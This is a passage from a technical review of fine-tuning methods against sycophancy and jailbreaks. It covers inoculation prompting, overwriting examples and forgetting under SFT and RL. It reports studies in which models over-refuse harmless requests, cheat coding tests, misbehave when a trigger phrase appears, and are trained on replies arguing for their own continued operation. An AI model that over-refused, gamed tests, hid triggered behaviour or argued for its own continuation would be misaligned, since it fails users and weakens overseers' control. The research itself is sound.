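Irpan and colleagues attribute such losses to stale data. Developers often reuse responses that an older model wrote, and training on them can lower a newer model's abilities towards the older one's. The responses may also follow a policy that the developer has since changed. Sampling fresh responses from the current model avoids both problems.

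The older model's weakness can't fully explain the table, though. Gemma 3 27B lost less than 2 points, while Gemma 2 2B lost 8, even though GPT-3.5 is probably stronger than Gemma 2 2B. Some of the harm may come from training on another model's text, whatever its quality.

### When consistency training goes too far

The same researchers used the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get a model to comply. They collected between 830 and 1,330 cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, and trained it to refuse both.

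After training, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9% of one set of attacks, down from 67.8%. But it also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious. The share it answered fell from 98% to 73% on one set of such requests and from 90% to 78% on another. Each of these two sets has only about 100 requests, but the larger drop is well outside the margin of error.

Here the stale data did better in one respect, as the model trained on refusals by Gemini 2.0 Flash still answered 87.5% of the requests in the first harmless set. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 wasn't old enough for its data to do much harm. Another possible reason is that this training was weaker, since the model also complied with 11.2% of the attacks instead of 2.9%.

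Every training response in this experiment was a refusal, so nothing in the data taught the model when to comply. The researchers left out examples of harmless requests to compare the methods in isolation, and expected adding them to fix the problem. An overwriting dataset in which the model always corrects the user has the same gap.

A variant called activation consistency training had milder side effects. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to an output. If $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ when the model reads prompt $p$, the loss is

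$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{altered}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The model learns to process the question as if the misleading text weren't there, and never trains on a response.

This worked about as well as ordinary consistency training against sycophancy, but less well against jailbreaks. After training, Gemini 2.5 Flash still complied with 52% of the first set of attacks, but it also answered 95% of the first set of harmless requests. The method suits system prompts because they come before the user's message, so the shared ending would include the whole message. But Irpan and colleagues put their misleading text in the user's message and didn't test system prompts.

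### What to leave out when sampling the response

To overwrite the agreement prompt, a developer can sample responses with the system prompt removed but the user's guess kept. The model then replies to the guess, as in "It's 56, not 54." But models are somewhat sycophantic even without such a prompt. In the tests above, the original Gemma 3 27B chose the user's wrong answer about a third of the time, so training on some of the sampled responses would reinforce the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

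The other option is to remove the user's guess as well, as in consistency training. This keeps the guess from influencing the response, but it also means the response can't address the guess. A model trained on such responses may say "56" without mentioning that the user proposed 54. For factual questions, a developer could combine the two options by sampling responses with the guess included and keeping only those whose answer matches the one the model gives without it.

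### Inoculation prompting

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this technique at the same time, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan's group trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits when it was trained without a system prompt. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after the prompt was removed, but often still used capitals.

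In one experiment, similar to the agreement prompt case, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a math problem and the assistant praises it, confirms it and works through the steps. The user's solution is always correct in this data, so the model learns to confirm wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced that sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. The method was fragile, since changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

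The usual explanation is that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. Suppose a model begins its reply to a wrong answer with "You're right" 5% of the time without the agreement prompt and 90% of the time with it (these numbers are invented). The loss on those words is $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ without the prompt and $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.1$ with it, so training with the prompt changes the model little.

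Wichers and colleagues turned this into a rough formula. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be how often the model shows a behaviour without the prompt, before and after training. Let $d$ be how often the behaviour appears in the training data, and $p$ how often the prompt already brings it out in the untrained model. Then

$$a_1 - a_0 = k\,(d - p)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change under the prompt that carries over when the prompt is absent. In a small test with eight traits, $k$ was usually close to 1.

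If all the training responses agree with the user and the prompt already produces 90% agreement, the formula predicts that unprompted agreement will rise by about 10 points. Without an inoculation prompt, $p$ is the model's normal agreement rate of 5%, and the predicted rise is 95 points. In line with this, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings.

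For overwriting, the formula predicts a change of −85 points, because the data contains little agreement ($d$ is about 5%) under a prompt that strongly produces it ($p$ is 90%). The actual change can't be that large, since agreement with wrong answers can't fall below zero. But the prediction suggests that overwriting a powerful prompt will make the model agree less even when the prompt is absent, and perhaps even when the user is right.

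### Why the behaviour stays attached to the prompt

In inoculation prompting, every training example rewards the unwanted behaviour with the prompt present. This never trains the model to resist the prompt, so anyone who supplies the prompt later can bring the behaviour back.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculation can leave a model worse than one trained without it. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. In another version, they trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of those models almost never gave the name without a system prompt, but gave it nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

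"When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the name back in some of the models, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt. Results varied greatly between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the name returned only under prompts worded very similarly to it.

Training a model on its own responses reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues had models write false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, then used the same prompt when training on those answers. Asked unrelated questions under that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers 12% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, and 22% if it had trained on another model's. Under similar or opposite prompts, the version trained on its own answers gave no harmful or hostile answers.

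Users can also easily find an inoculation prompt by accident, because it is ordinary English. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) proposes replacing it with a newly trained token and deleting the token before release, so that users can't type it.

The technique had other side effects in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues:

- After inoculated training on code that cheated its tests, Qwen2.5-7B cheated more when told to and complied with more harmful requests in general. Two other models complied with slightly fewer.
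- In two of the four settings, the protection seemed to weaken as training went on.
- Inoculating a model against playfulness also stopped it learning empathy, probably because a prompt that asks for playful replies makes them more empathetic too.

Inoculation prompting suits a developer whose training data is contaminated with sycophancy, but not one who expects operators to write "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes", because it leaves the model just as likely to follow that instruction.

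### Does overwriting teach a model to ignore system prompts?

Real datasets usually contain some good responses, so a developer who adds an inoculation prompt to every example will also add it to those, creating overwriting examples. Some researchers worried that these examples would teach a model to ignore its system prompt in general, and advised against using a prompt that doesn't describe the response.

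Wichers replied on LessWrong that he hadn't seen this happen. He had trained Qwen2-7B on a dataset in which half the coding solutions were correct and half cheated the test, and every example included the same instruction to cheat. He tried three such instructions, and each produced a model that wrote better code than the original. He pointed out that the model was still following the rest of its prompt, which described the function to write.

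Tan's group got a different result with another half-and-half dataset. It contained 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked with a trigger phrase, and 6,000 of secure code without it. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did little to stop the model learning to misbehave when the trigger appeared. A prompt describing the assistant as malicious only when an unusual token appeared, which fit all 12,000 examples, worked well. These results concern how well inoculation works with mixed data, not whether the model still followed other prompts.

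Wichers's result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen2-7B was a base model, with no earlier training in following instructions, and none of the instructions to cheat affected it before fine-tuning, so it had no habit of obeying them to lose. His team also put the instructions in the user's message, where they had found that instructions did less damage to the model's abilities than in the system prompt. And a coding score doesn't measure whether a model still replies in French when told to.

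The team later ran a more direct test. They trained Qwen2-7B on only good responses, with and without an instruction to misbehave, then measured its IFEval score. The instruction made no difference when the responses were correct code, but it lowered the score when they were polite replies to Reddit posts, so the worry is justified in at least some cases. IFEval puts its instructions in the user's message, so even this test doesn't measure obedience to system prompts.

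The most useful evidence is in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026). They used six datasets in which most responses combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one, the assistant introduced itself and then flattered the user, and the inoculation prompt began "You are a sycophantic assistant". For 5% of the examples, they had clean responses, without the unwanted trait. They repeated these clean examples to make up a quarter of the training data, and gave them varied prompts instead of the inoculation prompt. Some of these prompts were neutral ("Be helpful"), some were irrelevant facts, and others asked for the opposite of the unwanted trait.

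In all six datasets, this left less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts than inoculating everything did, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. The gains remained when the researchers repeated the clean examples equally often in both methods, so the prompts themselves made a difference.

They then added overwriting examples by replacing some of the bad responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted trait under that prompt weakened roughly in proportion to the share replaced, so replacing half the responses made it about half as strong. The wanted trait remained strong, and behaviour under ordinary prompts hardly changed on average.

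This suggests that overwriting can weaken one prompt without disrupting behaviour under others, at least when a quarter of the training data shows the model behaving well under other prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found no clear difference on IFEval between their method and ordinary fine-tuning, but they report that result for the version without overwriting examples. Researchers could settle the dispute by overwriting one system prompt, with and without positive examples for other prompts, and then testing the model on a wide range of system prompts.

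### What the positive examples need to cover

A dataset for overwriting the agreement prompt should include an example of each behaviour that the model might wrongly give up.

| What to include | Example | Over-correction it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Other system prompts | "Reply in French", followed by a French reply | Ignoring every system prompt |
| Other instructions in the same prompt | "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes. Sign your replies 'Ada'", followed by a signed correction | Ignoring the whole prompt because one line is bad |
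| Users who are right | The agreement prompt and "I think it's 56", followed by "Yes, 56" | Contradicting users by reflex |
| Ordinary questions | "Why does ice float?" with no system prompt, followed by an ordinary answer | Correcting people who haven't made a mistake |
| Long reasoning | The agreement prompt and a wrong answer to a hard problem, followed by a full solution | Replying to hard problems with a one-line correction |

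The other system prompts should vary. In Dymkiewicz's experiments, using a range of prompts for the clean examples suppressed the unwanted trait better than using only "You are a helpful assistant." This kind of data may also improve a model's obedience to system prompts as well as protect it. In *A Closer Look at System Message Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on system prompts from real applications, with both friendly and hostile user messages, and it followed system prompts considerably better afterwards.

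Some of the prompts the model is trained to keep following should resemble the unwanted one. Dubiński's models reacted to prompts that shared only a few words with the training prompt, so a model that learns to resist "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes" might also resist "Agree on a delivery date with the user". Examples in which the model obeys the second prompt would teach it to tell the two prompts apart.

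Developers can easily leave out training examples in which the user's suggestion is correct. If the suggestion is always wrong, the model can learn to rule it out, which raises its chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question from 25% to 33%. Chua's group avoided this by choosing the suggested answer at random, so that it was sometimes correct. Irpan's group describe using only wrong suggestions in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to reject whatever the user proposed would get a perfect score on their sycophancy test. Developers therefore need to test with correct suggestions too.

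Including ordinary questions in the training data guards against the general push away from agreement that the inoculation formula predicts. Chua and colleagues used general instructions for half of their training examples, with responses written by the same model. How many such examples to include and who should write them are separate questions.

Including long reasoning in the training data matters because corrections tend to be short. A dataset full of replies like "It's 56, not 54" also trains the model to answer mathematics questions in one line, which could do the same damage as training for brevity. Chua's group used equal numbers of step-by-step and direct answers to keep performance steady on both. This mix also reduced the average effect of the other misleading cues on the model's reasoning by 37%, compared with 30% for direct answers alone. A wrong suggestion can bias every step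 of a solution towards it, and a short correction gives the model no practice in resisting that.

The positive examples need more careful checking than the overwriting examples. When Dymkiewicz's group deliberately put bad responses under ordinary prompts, the unwanted trait spread substantially, but putting good responses under the inoculation prompt had little effect on behaviour elsewhere. For the agreement prompt, the most damaging mistake would be an example where the model accepts a wrong answer without a system prompt telling it to.

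## Why abilities outside the training data fall

Because the SFT loss scores only the training examples, a model's other outputs can change in any way without raising it.

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output for an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ is $w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its weights start at $w = (1, 1)$. A developer trains it to output 0 instead of 2 for the input $(1, 1)$. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training lowers them by equal amounts until they reach $(0, 0)$. This also lowers the output for $(1, 0)$ from 1 to 0, which the developer did not intend.

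Other weights would have worked too, since any pair that sums to zero gives the right output for $(1, 1)$. If the developer adds a positive example, the input $(1, 0)$ with its original output of 1, only $w = (1, -1)$ satisfies both examples.

| Training examples | Final weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
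| (1, 1) → 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) → 0 and (1, 0) → 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The positive example preserves the output for $(1, 0)$, but the output for $(0, 1)$ now falls further, to −1 instead of 0. Adding $(0, 1)$ as another positive example wouldn't help, because no two weights can produce all three outputs. A larger model has more capacity, and Marek and colleagues concluded that learning without forgetting requires enough of it.

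In a linear model, one training step on an input $x$ changes the output for another input $x'$ in proportion to $x \cdot x'$. This product is zero for $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so training on the first alone doesn't change the output for the second. In a language model, the change depends on the overlap between the two examples' gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects each output. Researchers can't tell from the text how much the gradients overlap, so they have looked for other ways to predict what a model will forget.

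### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

One clue comes from comparing SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and RL by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Both methods used the same questions. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. For RL, the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including MMLU and IFEval.

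At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while the SFT models did not. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses in other abilities. In SFT on the chemistry questions, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all faced much the same trade-off between accuracy on the new task and earlier ability.

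*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with other models and tasks. In the table below, "gain" is the improvement on the training task, and "loss" is the average fall on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Countdown is a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

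| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

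Shenfeld's group attributes the difference to how much each method changes the model. To test this with little compute, they trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, naming any even digit counted as correct. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Because many labellings are correct, some training sets require a much bigger change to the network than others.

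Forgetting followed the same curve for RL and SFT when plotted against the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits. This curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights explained only 34–58% and changes in activations 52–55%. In the language model experiments, KL divergence explained 71%.

A short derivation from the same paper shows why RL tends to make small changes. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities over complete answers to one question, and $S$ the set of correct answers. Any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers satisfies

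$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The other term on the right is zero only if $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the distribution of the model's own answers after removing the wrong ones. RL pushes the model towards that distribution because it samples the model's answers and reinforces the correct ones.

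Suppose a model solves a problem by factoring 50% of the time, by drawing a graph 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. If it is trained to give only correct answers and uses the two methods in their original proportions, its divergence from the original model is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$. If it learns from a teacher who always draws a graph, the divergence is $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$. Both trained models are always right, but the one that learned from the teacher has changed much more.

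### Does the training method matter, or the data?

RL and SFT differ in several ways, so Shenfeld's group tested methods that combine features of both. In one, the model repeatedly sampled its own answers and trained only on the correct ones, with no penalty for mistakes. It forgot roughly as little as with full RL. In another, the model learned from other models' right and wrong answers and forgot roughly as much as with SFT, so learning from mistakes doesn't explain why models forget less with RL.

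SFT isn't harmful in itself either. In the digit experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original network's own outputs, and SFT on those labels preserved more of the network's earlier abilities than RL did. When they used SFT to train a fresh model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, the fresh model matched the RL-trained one. This is encouraging for training on a system prompt's effects, since the basic recipes all use SFT.

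However, the methods that made language models forget a lot all used text from other models, so it's unclear whether a model needs fresh samples throughout training to avoid forgetting, or just its own text. Chen and colleagues tested this by having each model answer the questions before training, then fine-tuning it on its own correct answers.

Training a model on its own answers often didn't prevent forgetting. After training on MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 35 points on other tasks if it had learned from its own answers, 29 if it had learned from a larger Llama's answers, and almost nothing if it had been trained with RL. Its own answers did help when it was trained on IFEval, where it lost 7 points, compared with 26 with the larger model's answers. When two Qwen models each wrote new answers before every pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

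The basic recipe for internalising a prompt may carry the same risk, because it also generates all its data in advance. Narrow data may again explain the contrast with the pirate experiment, since Chen's model was trained on 12,000 multiple-choice questions in a single format. The high learning rate may also have contributed.

RL can preserve old knowledge better even though it corresponds to minimising reverse KL, and the student with the lower reverse KL in the earlier comparison missed one of the teacher's two good openings. Chen's group studied this with bell curves, one standing for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the trained model is a single bell curve, reverse KL moves it away from the old knowledge and causes slightly more forgetting than forward KL. If the model has two curves, reverse KL can move the spare one towards the new task and leave the other alone, while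 forward KL takes probability away from the old one. A language model that already does many things is probably more like the second case. When the new task was far from anything the model already did, reverse KL also caused forgetting.

### Limits of the KL rule

In Chen's language model experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. RL on Countdown gave Llama-3.2-1B a KL divergence of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks, while training on its own MMLU answers gave a divergence of 39.3 and caused the 35-point loss. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation when they trained models on invented news stories, but often a negative one for biomedical text. Each of their comparisons included only six trained models.

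The two-weight model shows why the rule can't hold in general. The weights $(0, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$ give the same output on the training input, so any distance measured there is the same for both, but only one of them has forgotten the input $(1, 0)$. A developer who adds positive examples can reduce forgetting without changing the divergence on the target task.

To guarantee anything about an old task, one needs the divergence on that task's inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the bound

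$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the length of a response in tokens, and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the average divergence per token on the old task. Keeping the divergence small on the new task protects the old one only if the two kinds of input are similar.

RL can also cause severe forgetting. *CFA* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images and text lost 25–39% on its worst-affected benchmark after RL on medical questions or puzzles. The same model lost about 1% after RL on a navigation task.

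### Training on another model's chat replies

The KL results don't show which abilities suffer. To find out, the pirate experiment's researchers used LoRA to train models on other models' replies to generic chat requests. They then tested each trained model on 200 problems each from MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

Most of the models kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval. Some did far worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, and on MATH-500 the losses were larger for harder problems. The damage therefore mostly affected problems that need long chains of reasoning. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference, so the damage didn't come from bad mathematics in the training data.

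The researchers considered four explanations.

**Copying a weaker teacher does not fully explain the losses.** Qwen models got worse even when they trained on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are much stronger. A line fitted across all the student-teacher pairs also predicted substantial losses for a student whose teacher was equally good.

**The loss of ability is only weakly related to how improbable the teacher's text is under the student model.** Students tended to lose more ability when they assigned lower probability to the teacher's replies. But when the researchers trained students on lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher, the lists did much less harm than the chat replies, even though the students assigned them lower probability.

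**Training may add noise to the weights**, which should damage abilities everywhere. To test this, researchers labeled half the training examples "mode A" in the system prompt and paired them with the student's own replies. They labeled the other half "mode B" and paired them with the teacher's replies. Models trained with LoRA kept their abilities in mode A but did worse in mode B. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, two Qwen models showed the same split, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got worse in both modes.

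The mode test shows that a model can lose an ability under one system prompt and keep it under another. A developer who trains a model to resist the system prompt "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes" could miss this loss by testing the model only without that prompt.

**The student picks up an unfamiliar way of reasoning.** The researchers favour this explanation. Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped after training on replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their earlier training taught them to solve problems in their own style, so they may solve them less well in another.

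The researchers describe the individual pieces of evidence for this as weak but the whole as convincing:

- Fine-tuning a damaged model on a few of its own earlier chat replies usually restored most of its mathematical ability.
- Starting a damaged Qwen model's solution with text from the original Qwen improved its accuracy quickly. The same text helped actual Llama models much less, so the benefit didn't come only from having part of the solution.
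- Two Qwen models that can reason before replying lost less if they trained on the teacher's replies with reasoning switched off and then took the tests with it on. The training never touched the text in which they did their working.
- Putting ten of the teacher's replies in the training prompt, a form of inoculation prompting, reduced the damage in some students. Using Qwen's replies as a control never did.

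Reply length could also contribute. A student trained on a teacher's shorter chat replies may learn to leave out steps, an effect a brevity prompt can also have. Restoring the student's old style would also restore those steps, so most of this evidence fits both explanations.

### The same content in different words

Replies from two models can differ in content as well as style, but the rewriting experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy kept the content roughly constant. GPT-4.1 wrote advice that gave weight to animal suffering, and then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit. The experiment repeated this with replies in which an assistant argues for its own continued operation.

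The student scored between 69% and 74% on GPQA Diamond before training, depending on the run. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% in the animal-welfare experiment and 69% in the other. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, lowered its score to between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered the score no more than the student's own did, which suggests that the teacher's similarity to the student matters more than its ability.

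Training data that kept the student's wording taught both traits less strongly than GPT-4.1's rewrites did. In a comparison with the larger Qwen model, GPT-4.1's rewrites produced an animal-welfare score of 2.03 out of 5, against 1.65 for Qwen's. A developer who uses on-model data may need more examples, or a stronger prompt when generating them, to get the same change in behaviour.

The damage also differed from that in the chat experiments. In the animal-welfare setting, scores on a set of MATH problems fell by similar amounts regardless of the rewriter, and MMLU scores showed no clear difference. An unfamiliar style may therefore harm different abilities in different models, and a single test can miss the harm.

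### Are surprising tokens to blame?

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* that training on surprising text causes forgetting. A token's perplexity measures how surprising it is to the model. It is one divided by the probability the model gave the token, so a token with a 25% probability has a perplexity of 4. They trained models on Python programming problems or competition mathematics, then tested them on other mathematics, science and database tasks.

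In one condition, the model trained on the datasets' own solutions. In another, it trained on its own correct solutions, to which it assigned much higher probability. In a third, it trained on the datasets' solutions, but the loss excluded the 20–24% of tokens with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 40%. The table gives the average relative change in score on the other tasks.

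| Model | Trained on | Dataset's solutions | Model's own solutions | Surprising tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Programming | −38.2% | −8.1% | +0.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mathematics | −36.7% | −1.7% | −2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Programming | −34.7% | +3.1% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | −14.1% | +0.3% | −0.3% |

Leaving out surprising tokens thus worked about as well as using the model's own text. But when Wu's group trained Gemma on programming, leaving out a random quarter of the tokens cut the loss from 38.2% to 8.6%, and leaving out the *least* surprising quarter cut it to 7.9%. So most of the benefit didn't depend on choosing surprising tokens, and it isn't clear where it came from.

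Leaving out surprising tokens may work simply by preventing most of the learning. Llama's weights changed by a total of 0.55 when it trained without those tokens, compared with 17.75 when it trained on every token. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues trained models on every token but limited the weight changes by other means. With changes about as small as those from leaving out surprising tokens, these models lost 3.5–11% on other tasks. However, a penalty on KL divergence almost eliminated the loss and still let the model improve a little at programming.

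De la Fuente and Conmy provide independent support. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 responses from Claude Opus that expressed a particular philosophy, and its GPQA score fell from about 70% to 48%. Leaving out the 5% of tokens to which the original model gave the lowest probability raised the score to 63%. When they trained all the weights, leaving out these tokens raised the score less, from 50.5% to 56.6%.

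These results are hard to reconcile with those for the number lists, which were more surprising than chat replies but did less harm. The difference may depend on why a token is surprising. Nobody can predict the next number in an arbitrary list, so a model trained on such lists learns little about how to write. An unexpected start to another model's solution reflects a different habit of reasoning, and training on it teaches that habit. If this explanation is right, perplexity is a useful warning sign when the responses are ordinary prose but a poor measure of harm in general. No experiment has yet tested this directly by varying the two kinds of surprise separately.

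When the system prompt asks for brevity, the surprising tokens include those that end a response early. The model learns to be brief from these tokens, so leaving surprising tokens out of training would protect its abilities partly by teaching it less of the behaviour the prompt asks for.

### Suppressed or erased

The quick recovery in the chat experiments suggests that the damaged models still had their mathematical ability but had stopped using it. A few generic chat replies contain no olympiad mathematics, so they can't have taught the models to solve those problems again. Two Qwen models also recovered after all their weights had been trained, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama recovered only partly.

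Repeated sampling is another way to tell whether the model has lost an ability or just uses it less often. Suppose the original model solves a problem 80% of the time and the trained model 20% of the time. With 16 attempts each, the trained model has a 97% chance of solving it at least once, so the 60-point gap nearly closes. If the trained model could no longer solve the problem at all, more attempts wouldn't help.

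The researchers gave a Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, before and after training it on Llama's replies. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed with more attempts but never fully closed. Much of the ability had survived, but the chance of success on some problems must have become very small. RL on olympiad problems restored performance in some models but not others.

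Fine-tuning can also lower scores by making a model fail to give a final answer. After De la Fuente and Conmy trained all the weights of Qwen3-32B on the philosophy responses, it gave a final answer to only about 71% of GPQA questions, compared with 98% before. Allowing longer responses wouldn't have helped, because when the model answered, it usually answered early. It was also less accurate than the original on the questions it did answer, so missing answers account for only part of the loss.

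Other work suggests that suppression comes first and erasure later. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models whose outputs adapt quickly to a narrower range of data while their internal representations drift slowly. A model between those two stages seems to have lost an ability that other prompts can still bring out. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) observed that recall of old facts can collapse when a model starts learning new ones, recover as training on the new facts continues, and then fade permanently. They could restore old facts in a pretrained model by removing a single shared direction from each weight update.

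SFT does change a model's internal representations, though. Shenfeld's group compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after learning a new task. On a scale where 1 means no change, the score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. So SFT may actually erase some abilities, although changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly in the group's digit experiment.

### How much widely used models forget

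The experiments so far mostly use narrow training sets, which might exaggerate the problem. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 widely used models with the versions they were trained from. They counted the questions each model answered correctly before training but incorrectly afterwards, and subtracted the number expected from guessing. They used this count instead of average scores because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others has the same average as before.

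In most models, forgetting was low (affecting fewer than 10% of questions) or moderate (10–20%), well below what earlier research on training models on one task after another would suggest. Training base models to follow instructions or to reason often improved their mathematics and logic, while forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training on small sets of reasoning examples caused very little forgetting.

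The clearest exceptions were models trained on a narrow set of coding problems, which forgot a lot. Many of their failures were in following instructions, such as putting answers inside Python code or giving a number when the answer should have been a letter. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure counts an ability as forgotten even when the model may still have it but fails to show it.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua et al., 2026) reports much larger losses. Scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33 points across 19 fine-tuned models, most of them popular models specialized for mathematics or coding. The mathematics models' IFEval scores fell from 71% to 53%. One coding model's score fell by 73 points on a test of answering questions in conversation.

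Tang's group fine-tuned three models to estimate nutrients from meal descriptions written in English. Of the group's experiments, this one comes closest to showing the risks of training on a system prompt. When a description was in another language, the original models replied in that language 77% of the time, and the trained models 2% of the time. The trained models also often estimated nutrients for inputs unrelated to food, such as "Hello, world!". They pointed out the problem in 23% of cases, compared with 99% for the original models.

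The two studies differ mainly in the models they chose. Harmon's collection includes many models trained on broad data, and its narrowly trained coding models also showed heavy forgetting. A dataset in which every reply is one sentence long, or every reply corrects the user, is at least as narrow as a set of meal descriptions. A developer who trains only on such a dataset should expect losses closer to those in Tang's experiments than to Harmon's typical result.

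## Where positive examples come from and how to train on them

The obvious source of positive examples is the original model's training data, but companies that release a model's weights rarely release that data. There are three substitutes.

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stored original training data | Covers what the model actually learned from | Rarely available, and its answers may be worse than the model's current ones |
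| Similar public data | Free, plentiful and varied | Different authors wrote it, in their own styles |
| Text the original model writes unprompted | Requires no data at all | Reads like web pages, not conversations |
| The original model's answers to ordinary instructions | Covers the situations in which people use the model | Requires a varied set of instructions, and repeats the model's faults |

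### Two early methods

OpenAI used stored data when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) recounts, reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but lowered its scores on several public tests, including SQuADv2 and DROP, which measure reading comprehension. To limit the damage, OpenAI mixed in text from GPT-3's original training data. For a customer's prompt $x$, the model's response $y$ and a pretraining text $u$, training maximised

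$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log \pi_\theta(u)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and the term with $\beta$ penalises the model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the model before reinforcement learning. The last term rewards it for still predicting pretraining text well. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining texts for every response.

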